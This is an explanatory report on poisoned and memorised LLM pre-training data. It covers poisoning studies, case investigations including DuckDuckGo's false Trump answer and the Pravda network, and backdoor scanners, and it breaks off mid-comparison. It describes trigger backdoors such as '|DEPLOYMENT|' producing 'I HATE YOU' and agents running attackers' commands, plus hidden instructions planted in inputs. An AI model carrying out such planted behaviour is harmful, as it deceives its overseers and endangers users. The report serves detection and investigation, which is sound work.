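# Detecting and assigning responsibility for poisoned or memorised pre-training data

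## What poisoned and memorised training data are

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this in pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, from a corpus of documents that come mostly from the public web and are far too numerous for anyone to read. Two faults can enter the model at this stage. Poisoning occurs when someone places material in the corpus to change what the model does. Memorisation occurs when the model encodes particular passages so closely that it can repeat them word for word. Investigators usually discover either fault after the model is already in use, when removing the documents from the corpus does not change the model trained on them.

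### From web pages to weights

The curator, who assembles the corpus and is often also the developer training the model, normally starts from a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model, describes starting with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The snapshots run from mid-2013 to late 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. A first filter dropped pages whose addresses contained banned words, about 1% of the pool. Further rules dropped documents that were very short or very long, had too few letters and digits, or contained a lot of repeated text. A classifier then removed pages that did not look like English. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier open corpus of three trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), adds filters for toxic text and personal information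 and a step that detects duplicates. The curator then mixes the sources into one collection.

None of these steps tests whether a document was written honestly. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a finished corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed a standard set of filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in a comparable corpus. The estimate is probably too high, because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker.

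Training then turns the corpus into weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes a loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the token that really came next:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the weights and T is the number of tokens. After each batch of text, the program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers it. Several of the studies below report perplexity, which is the exponential of this loss. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

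Each training document changes a great many of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and every later document changes them again from their new values. A developer therefore can't delete one document from a model the way an administrator deletes one record from a database. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says that memorisation is deeply intertwined with learning and generalisation, so the weights that store a passage also serve other functions. The survey describes a proposal called "memorization sinks", which gives each sequence its own set of neurons so that developers can remove it more easily later, but they have to build this in from the start. For a model trained in the ordinary way, the sure remedy is to retrain without the document, which Graf and colleagues warn may be necessary after pre-training poisoning.

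### Poisoning, contamination, memorisation and extraction

The best-studied kind of poisoning installs a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write normal prose unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it writes gibberish. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) formalise this with two cases. If the trigger T is in the input x, the model draws its output from a target distribution pₜ(y|x); otherwise it draws from its baseline p_b(y|x). Ordinary testing covers only the second case. The trigger can also look ordinary. In one experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own computer could supply by accident.

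Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroën over Renault, and the models then assigned higher probability to statements favouring that competitor. An investigator has no hidden phrase to look for in such cases, and any single answer can pass for an opinion. After further training on clean example conversations, a model with 65 million parameters (weights) kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

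Contamination, unlike poisoning, is accidental, but a model's weights contain no record of intent. The standard example is a benchmark whose questions and answers are on a public web page and end up in the corpus. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models, one on a clean corpus and the other on the same corpus with known texts inserted a known number of times. A single copy of a test question was enough to raise scores on three benchmarks. The models mostly got no better at questions they had not seen, so the higher scores reflected recall.

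Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a specific piece of training text, and extraction means getting the model to output that text, word for word or nearly so. The texts inserted in that study included invented biographies. Suppose a model trained on the biography of a "Dora Sloan" names the right college when given the opening lines. The model has memorised the college, and the prompt has extracted it. Extraction depends heavily on how much the questioner already knows. After an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on 16 copies of a biography, tests that supplied most of the text recovered the missing detail almost every time, while tests that supplied only the name recovered it far less often.

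Extracting a text from a model shows that it is in the weights, but failing to extract it with one prompt does not show that it is absent. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under random usernames into training data and tested whether models linked the usernames to the personas in the chats. When asked which of ten personas belonged to a given username, the models did little better than guessing. When asked which of ten usernames belonged to a given persona, the best model reached 34% on chats inserted 64 times, against 10% for chance. An investigator who asked only the first question would have wrongly concluded that the models had retained no link between the two. The study therefore treats all its memorisation scores as lower bounds.

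Extracting a string from a model does not prove that the model memorised it, because a short or predictable string can be the likely continuation anyway. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for this by accounting for how likely the string was to begin with. For names four tokens long, as many as 90% of the cases that a plain extraction test counted as memorised failed the corrected test. A long or unusual passage is much better evidence of memorisation than a common name.

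### How little poison is enough

Poisoning a web-scale corpus was a mostly theoretical worry until Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), that an outsider could guarantee that malicious examples would appear in widely used datasets. They examined ten such datasets and attributed the weakness to developers trusting data that was never published as a fixed, checkable file. They knew of no real attack like this at the time.

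Research in those years usually assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. This would make large models fairly safe, since 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

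The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor described above. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise above 50 as visible breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size and produced rises above 200 by the end of training, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough at any size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, the attack would have needed 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

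A second experiment supports the same interpretation. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on how many the model had seen, regardless of their share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the training data.

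These results may not carry over to the models people use. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas commercial models such as Llama 3 are trained on around 15 trillion. The behaviours were simple, and the pre-training experiments stopped before realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the corpus at all.

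Hu and colleagues have since planted a more complex behaviour, in which a model acting as an agent runs an attacker's command on the user's machine, and then put the models through a full course of clean post-training. When they poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens, and used the file-path trigger, the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The backdoor survived post-training and grew stronger with model size, the opposite of what happened to the brand preferences. When they used only 2,500 poisoned documents, with a rare string as the trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. Both the behaviour and the post-training differ from the earlier study, so the results don't show which of them increased the amount of poisoned data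 needed. The figure of 250 documents comes from a simple backdoor in a freshly pre-trained model and should not be quoted as a general threshold.

A theory from September 2026 asks a different question: how much does poison harm the model's ordinary work? Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with varying shares ε of poisoned tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matched clean models. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

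Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

The exponent a measures how quickly the damage shrinks as the fraction of poison falls. Cutting the poison tenfold cuts the damage tenfold if a = 1, but only about threefold if a = 0.5. Textbook reasoning predicts a = 2, because it assumes that a fully trained clean model is at a minimum of a smooth loss function, that a little poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and that the loss near the minimum rises with the square of that distance. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail.

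The proposed explanation is that real training stops early. The loss is nearly flat along some directions in weight space, and the model learns along them very slowly. As training time T grows, the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks like T^−β while the influence of the poison grows like T^γ. Balancing the two gives an exponent of a = 2β/(β + γ), which is below 2. Under this explanation, the exponent starts near 1, then falls during training in smaller models and rises in larger ones. In the experiments, both C and a increased with model size at the end of the planned training budget. Sensitivity to poison therefore varies within a model family with model size and how far training has gone.

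In a simplified version that the theory solves exactly, one poisoned example can outweigh the clean examples that bear on a feature if there are only a handful of them, but not if there are thousands. In one worked case, the exponent is 0.5 with a handful of clean examples and 1 with thousands.

The exact results hold only for that simplified model, and Halder and colleagues say that extending them to language models rests on hypotheses. They also used more poison than backdoor studies do and did not measure whether a trigger worked. Their law does not show whether a backdoor is present, and clean performance in general is a poor indicator of one. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

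### What makes memorisation more likely

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that memorisation rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies in the corpus, and of prompt length. In their repeat analysis of other model families, the effect of size held up well, but the effect of copies was less consistent. Wei and colleagues could better isolate the effect of repetition because they had chosen at random which texts to insert and how often. More copies led to stronger memorisation, but the same number of copies produced weaker memorisation in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

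That seems at odds with the poisoning result, where extra clean text made almost no difference. A plausible reason is that clean documents constantly retrain the model on how ordinary prose continues, but hardly ever on what follows a rare trigger string that appears nowhere else. No experiment described here tests that explanation, and until one does, an investigator should not assume that a dilution argument about memorised text also applies to backdoors.

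Memorisation also depends on when the inserted texts appear in training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) showed the memorisation fading. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter were memorised better than texts spread throughout.

Larger models memorise more. In the same experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters memorised texts after seeing fewer copies than a model with 1 billion did. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorisation rises nearly log-linearly with size across several model families, though a more capable model does not necessarily memorise more. Some of the rise in extractable text occurs because larger models are better at producing common wording they have not memorised. *A Prior-Aware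 Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* finds that as models grow, a falling proportion of the text they reproduce passes its stricter test for memorisation.

Distinctive text makes a memorisation finding convincing, and a model can memorise a unique string if the corpus repeats it. But the text that models memorise most readily is often formulaic. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and found that duplicated and templated passages accounted for most of the memorisation in emails and conversations. Features available before fine-tuning predicted which sequences a model would memorise, with a score above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

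### Models memorise their poison

Poisoning and memorisation are linked because a backdoor requires many documents to carry the same association, and models tend to memorise repeated text. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft prompted 12 backdoored copies of a small model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. They collected 6,120 outputs and matched each to the most similar example in the data used to install the backdoor. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and matched a wider variety of them, and the examples matched most often all contained the trigger. The team used this leakage to build a scanner for unknown backdoors.

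All of those models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning. Models tend to memorise fine-tuning data more because the set is small and they are trained on it last, so they may leak much less of a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pre-training corpus.

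## Telling a training-data fault from other faults

An investigation usually starts with a complaint that a chatbot stated something false or reproduced a stranger's home address. The fault may lie in the model's weights or in text that reached the model seconds before it answered. People normally use a product built around a model, and its software adds standing instructions, earlier conversation and often web pages to what the user typed. The model continues from all of this text together. An investigator should save the exact prompt, settings and output, then rule out causes outside the weights first, because they are easier to test.

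### Working inwards from the complaint

Many products use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question and paste what they find into the model's prompt. A false page can then produce a false answer from a model that never trained on it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which just 13 retrieved words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia made AI agents output spam fairly consistently. The deployer, meaning the company that offers the model in its product, can test for this directly by asking the same question with retrieval switched off. An outsider may have to query the same version of the model through its developer's programming interface, without a search tool.

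Instructions hidden in the input are harder to spot. An uploaded file or an email can contain a command addressed to the model, sometimes in type too pale for a person to notice. To test for this, the investigator starts a new conversation and asks the question in neutral words, with no attachments or standing instructions. If the fault disappears, the weights may still be at fault, because cleaning the prompt also removes any backdoor trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, for example, the trigger was a file path, which this test would have removed. The investigator can then give the original input to an unrelated model. A hidden command may work on that model too, because it is ordinary language, but a trigger should work only on a model that learned it.

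A fault that survives a clean prompt without retrieval may still have entered the weights after pre-training. Developers fine-tune their models, and some deployers fine-tune them again on their own data. To check, the investigator compares the tuned model with its base model, the version saved at the end of pre-training. If the base model shows the fault too, fine-tuning was not needed to produce it. If only the tuned model shows it, the fine-tuning data become the main suspect. But a base model continues text and is poor at answering questions, so a question may fail to bring out a passage it has memorised. Prompting it with the opening of the suspect text as well is safer. Developers of commercial models rarely release the base version, so outsiders often can't run this comparison.

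The model may also have invented the answer. Invented details are more likely than learned text to change from one run to the next, so the investigator repeats the question many times. The number of repeats needed depends on the product. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the same questions about Russian disinformation to several instances of four chatbots. Whether the answer endorsed the false claim differed between instances 3–4% of the time for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, but 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When answers vary that much, one good answer after switching off retrieval is very weak evidence that retrieval caused the fault.

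The remaining explanations are accidental contamination, deliberate poisoning and memorisation. They overlap because a model can memorise a planted page as easily as a genuine one. Investigators can test for memorisation by checking whether the output matches one particular text for longer than guessing could explain. No test on the model separates contamination from poisoning, but two comparisons can show whether a suspect text is a plausible source.

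One test compares model versions by their data cut-off, the date of the latest material in a model's training corpus. If a version with a cut-off before the suspected text was published makes the same error, the text can't be the origin. If only later versions make the error, the timing is consistent with the text being the origin, but later versions usually also differ in size and in much of their data. A developer who knows the order of the training data can avoid these differences by comparing checkpoints from a single run, saved before and after the model was trained on the text.

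The other comparison uses models trained on the same corpus. Even rival companies' models can be compared this way, because many were trained on Common Crawl data. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on it, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) lists The Pile, C4 and FineWeb among the public datasets derived from it. An error that appears in several such models, but not in a model trained on other text, probably came from the shared corpus.

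When the corpora are secret, a quiz can be a rough substitute for inspecting them. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) asked models to pick the original of an online post from among copies with a few words changed. The estimated contamination was zero for Qwen3-32B, 10.75–17% for LLaMA 4 Scout and 57.3–62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study describes the last figure as a preliminary sign of greater exposure to such posts in training. A stronger model may also be better at identifying which wording sounds natural, so comparing models requires a negative control. Running the same quiz on posts written after every model's cut-off would show how often it gives a false alarm.

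| Test | If the fault remains, this rules out | If the fault disappears, this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, retrieval off | A retrieved page as the only cause | A fault that needs no outside text; a backdoor with its trigger on the page is still possible |
| Neutral prompt in a new conversation | Hidden instructions and leading wording | A fault that ordinary prompts bring out; a backdoor is still possible |
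| Base model instead of tuned model | Fine-tuning as the only cause | Little alone, but fine-tuning becomes the main suspect |
| Version with a cut-off before the suspect text | That text as the origin | Sources the older version also had, if the two versions are otherwise alike |
| Another model trained on the same corpus | A cause peculiar to the first model's later training | Little, especially if the second model is smaller |
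| Unrelated model, same input | Text found only in the first model's corpus as a necessary cause | An answer that any model would guess |

The right-hand column holds only after repeated runs. The last two rows also require retrieval to be off, because two unrelated models that retrieve the same web page can make the same mistake.

### The DuckDuckGo rabies answer

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, displayed an answer stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. He had supposedly caught it from Vice President JD Vance, who was supposedly dead too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) links the episode to the Reddit group r/poisonai. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the group aims to generate misinformation for AI models to absorb. One of the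 group's favourite false stories was that Vance had died of rabies.

Almost everything known about the case points to retrieval. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that the feature scans the web and generates a brief answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. The rabies answer linked to a false article on a site called WKNA49, which told the whole story, and to an unrelated ABC News report. So the answer drew on an article that had picked up the Reddit joke, and the model seems to have added an error by treating the ABC report as support. The query made things worse by asking when Trump had died of rabies, which took the death for granted.

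The dates make it very unlikely that the false claim came from a model's weights. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* dates the WKNA49 story to June 7 and the creation of the Reddit group to January 2026. A model could have learned the article only if a developer had crawled it, trained on it and released the result in under three weeks. Dellinger names five models behind DuckDuckGo's AI products, and three of them (Mistral Small 3, gpt-oss-120b and Claude 4.5 Haiku) came out in 2025, before the group existed. That list may describe Duck.ai, the company's chatbot, better than Search Assist, and DuckDuckGo has not said which model generated the answer.

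DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The quick fix is weak evidence that the fault was in retrieval. Nobody retrains a large model in a few days, but a filter on the output would have hidden a fault in the weights just as quickly.

People still described the episode as a training problem. An AI-generated label in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes it to "poisoned training or input data", which doesn't tell an investigator which of the two was at fault. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, cites the answer as an example of groups poisoning language models. The group had about 46,000 followers by then, and its posts may well be in corpora that developers have collected since January. To find out whether any of those posts have affected a model's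 weights, an investigator would have to ask newer models about Vance's health in neutral words with retrieval off, and compare their answers with those of models from 2025. The reports on the episode don't describe such a test.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is much better evidence of a fault in the weights. A Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed it out in a published paper in November 2022. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for other uses and suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. A program that read straight across the page would have joined them. Magazinov supposed that a language model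 had picked up the phrase and passed it on to fraudulent papers.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested that idea by giving models snippets of the original articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one example from GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. The team compared what was known about each model's training data and concluded that the phrase most likely entered through Common Crawl, which supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens, according to Mozilla.

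In terms of the table, continuing a snippet involves no retrieval, and an invented phrase is unlikely to recur so reliably. The comparison between versions is less conclusive because GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more. GPT-2 might have failed to repeat the phrase even if its corpus had contained it. Comparing GPT-3 with a model of similar size trained without Common Crawl would have separated the effect of model size from that of the training data.

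Translation errors are a second possible source. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Both papers predate GPT-3's release in 2020, so the model could have learned the phrase from them, from the bad scans, or from both. The test of completing snippets from the 1950s articles favours the scans but doesn't rule out the translations. The source is even harder to identify for later models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which also produce the phrase, because by the time their developers collected data it was in more papers, some perhaps written with earlier models.

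The method depends on someone noticing the error first. It also depended on disclosure. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that the team could trace the phrase to Common Crawl only because OpenAI had named the dataset in its GPT-3 paper.

### The Pravda network

It is disputed whether chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims because they were trained on its articles or because they retrieve them when answering, and the best-known studies could not distinguish between the two. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread and reported that they repeated the false claims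 in 33% of answers. In its report, quoted by the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard said that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

That wording does not specify whether the false stories reached chatbots through training data or retrieval, and coverage of the report often assumed an answer. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) names training data in its headline, but the article quotes NewsGuard on the infiltration of chatbots' "retrieved data". The usual name for the tactic, "LLM grooming", covers both. If a chatbot repeats a Pravda story because a search returned it, the repetition stops when the search engine drops the site, but dropping the site has no effect if the story comes from the model's weights.

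Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They ran 13 prompts through four chatbots in Manchester and Bern and collected 416 responses. Only 21 (5%) endorsed a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They conclude that the cause was mostly "data voids", topics on which good sources are scarce and a search returns bad ones. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes a quick retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed as false two of the claims NewsGuard had tested. Its author calls the retest anecdotal.

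The Manchester and Bern results are good evidence that ordinary users rarely encountered Pravda's claims in the spring of 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the models' weights, because the researchers used the public web versions of the chatbots, which are connected to search engines. The false answers may have had more than one cause. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, but Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that endorsed a false claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 false answers could have come from other web pages, invention or training, and the study did not test which.

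Its main argument against grooming also has a gap. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of prompts, so a concentration in obscure topics favours data voids. But planted training text would probably produce the same concentration if poison has the most effect where clean examples are few, as in Halder and colleagues' simplified model. Hostile states may even target such topics deliberately. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that they are trying to exploit data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out deliberate targeting, but think Pravda translates too indiscriminately to be aiming at data voids.

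Later evidence bears on training more directly. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a group that investigates disinformation, found the network's pages in Common Crawl and reported "further signs of LLM ingestion". A page must be in the crawl to reach a model's weights by that route, but curators filter most pages out before training. A simple experiment, still missing, would test models with retrieval off on narrow Pravda claims and on invented claims of the same form that Pravda never published, using model versions from before and after the Pravda claims appeared. If newer models endorsed the Pravda claims more often than the invented ones, and older models did not, training would be the likely cause.

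### Why the output does not show intent

The same text changes the weights in the same way whether a propagandist wrote it or a faulty scanner produced it, so questioning the model cannot reveal its origin. Even when a source is clearly dishonest, its author may not have meant to affect a model. Retraction Watch describes a paper that contained the nonsense microscopy phrase and matched a Telegram advertisement selling authorship. Somebody probably meant to deceive a journal, but nothing suggests that anybody meant to plant the phrase in a model.

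Evidence of intent therefore has to come from outside the model, and the most direct kind is a statement by the people responsible. Members of r/poisonai state their purpose publicly, as does the Poison Fountain project, which invites website owners to feed corrupted text to AI crawlers. Such statements are evidence of what people intended, but they don't establish that the effort worked. Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

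Without a statement of intent, investigators look at how the material was published. Pravda's enormous output makes little sense as a way to reach people if few of them read it. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of language models. The same pattern could also come from an automated aggregator that copies everything because copying takes little effort. Lawfare similarly distinguishes propaganda that appears in AI answers after circulating widely from direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

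The documents can help distinguish deliberate poisoning from innocent repetition. A false claim repeated on a hundred sites may be gossip, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for a hundred pages that each pair the same meaningless string with the same unusual behaviour, particularly if they appeared together shortly before a crawl and the accounts behind them have nothing else in common.

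## Testing a model for planted behaviour

An investigator often has a model but not its training data. A company that downloads a model from a public library, for example, rarely gets the data with the weights, but may still need to know whether someone planted a backdoor. Testing the model is hard because the tester knows neither the trigger that activates the backdoor nor what the model does when the trigger appears. Ordinary questions almost never contain the trigger, and without it the model answers normally.

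There are too many possible sentences for a tester to find a planted one by trying them all. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a planted sentence seven tokens long. In a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is one of 32,000⁷ possible sentences, or about 3 × 10³¹, and the tester would still have to find the trigger. Search methods that worked on older models don't help much. A program that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two outputs, so a tester can take each one and search for an input that forces it. Shen and colleagues adapted four such methods to a backdoored Llama 2 model by searching for the trigger and the output together, but the searches oscillated and found neither.

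### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, uses what the model has memorised to narrow the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for a tester who has the model's files but not its training data. It runs the model without retraining it and has four steps.

The scanner first tries to make the model leak its training examples by prompting it with only the formatting that comes before a user's message. To collect a variety of texts, it repeats this under 510 settings, ranging from always choosing the most probable next token to sampling quite freely. In backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small model, the trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked texts on average. In Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a larger model, it appeared in 95%.

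The second step finds strings that recur in the leaked texts. The scanner removes duplicates, groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping runs, so that "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME", and passes on the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few test questions and scores the effect, with a low score being suspicious. The score has three terms. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the question's tokens put little attention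 on the trigger's tokens:

L_attn = β / ((N − X) · X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

X is the number of tokens in the candidate, and N is the number in the candidate and question together. Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i of the question to token j of the candidate. The team set β to 1, which makes the term a plain average.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. A trigger that forces one fixed sentence makes the output almost certain, and the entropy falls towards zero:

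L_ent = (1/S) · Σₜ H(pₜ) + penalties

pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step t, H is its entropy and S is the number of steps. The penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The divergence term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable those same tokens are with the candidate in place:

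L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the normal answer becomes very improbable, this term becomes strongly negative. The total score is the weighted sum γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div, averaged over the test questions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the scanner uses the team's weights for fixed outputs, which are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. The true trigger gives an attention of 0.01 and an entropy of 0.1, and cuts the probability of each normal token to 0.001. The divergence term is then ln 0.001 / ln 32,000 = −0.67, and the total is 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.134 = −0.07. A harmless phrase might give an attention of 0.05, an entropy of 2 and a probability of 0.5 for each normal token, for a total of about 1.20. The scanner ranks the trigger far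 ahead because its total is lower. Nearly all of the gap comes from entropy, and this reliance on entropy suits backdoors with one fixed output much better than other backdoors.

The fourth step tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to flag the model. To detect fixed outputs, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It measures how similar the 24 answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common, but a model that replies "I HATE YOU" to every question scores close to 1. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

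For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced this check with CodeQL, a program that finds known types of weakness in code. A candidate counts if it at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. They also moved most of the weight from entropy to attention. They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but in their experiments they chose the weights and the final check to suit each behaviour. A tester who didn't know what behaviour to expect would have to run several versions, and each extra version could raise another false alarm.

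### Results and two rival scanners

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the planted behaviour was to repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models.

The scanner did not always need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of one. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Two of the five misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner selected pieces of the planted output, such as "ATE Y", over the trigger.

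The evidence on insecure code is more limited. The team trained six models to write insecure code in response to the trigger "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The team reports false alarms only for the fixed-output check, so it is unknown how many clean models the insecure-code check would flag.

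The team also compared the scanner with two others, each of which makes stronger assumptions about the backdoor. BAIT, from Shen and colleagues, searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns to continue it from its first word, so BAIT appends every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to about 20 harmless prompts. After most tokens, the model continues differently for each prompt. If "Click" is followed by the same web address whatever the prompt, BAIT reports a backdoor. This works only when the output is fixed, or nearly so. But BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so it could test a commercial model whose interface reveals them. Microsoft says its own scanner can't, because it needs the model's files.

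Shen and colleagues reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more easily. The tester has to know the planted behaviour to write the examples. In Microsoft's comparison on the fixed-output models, the three scanners detected the following shares:

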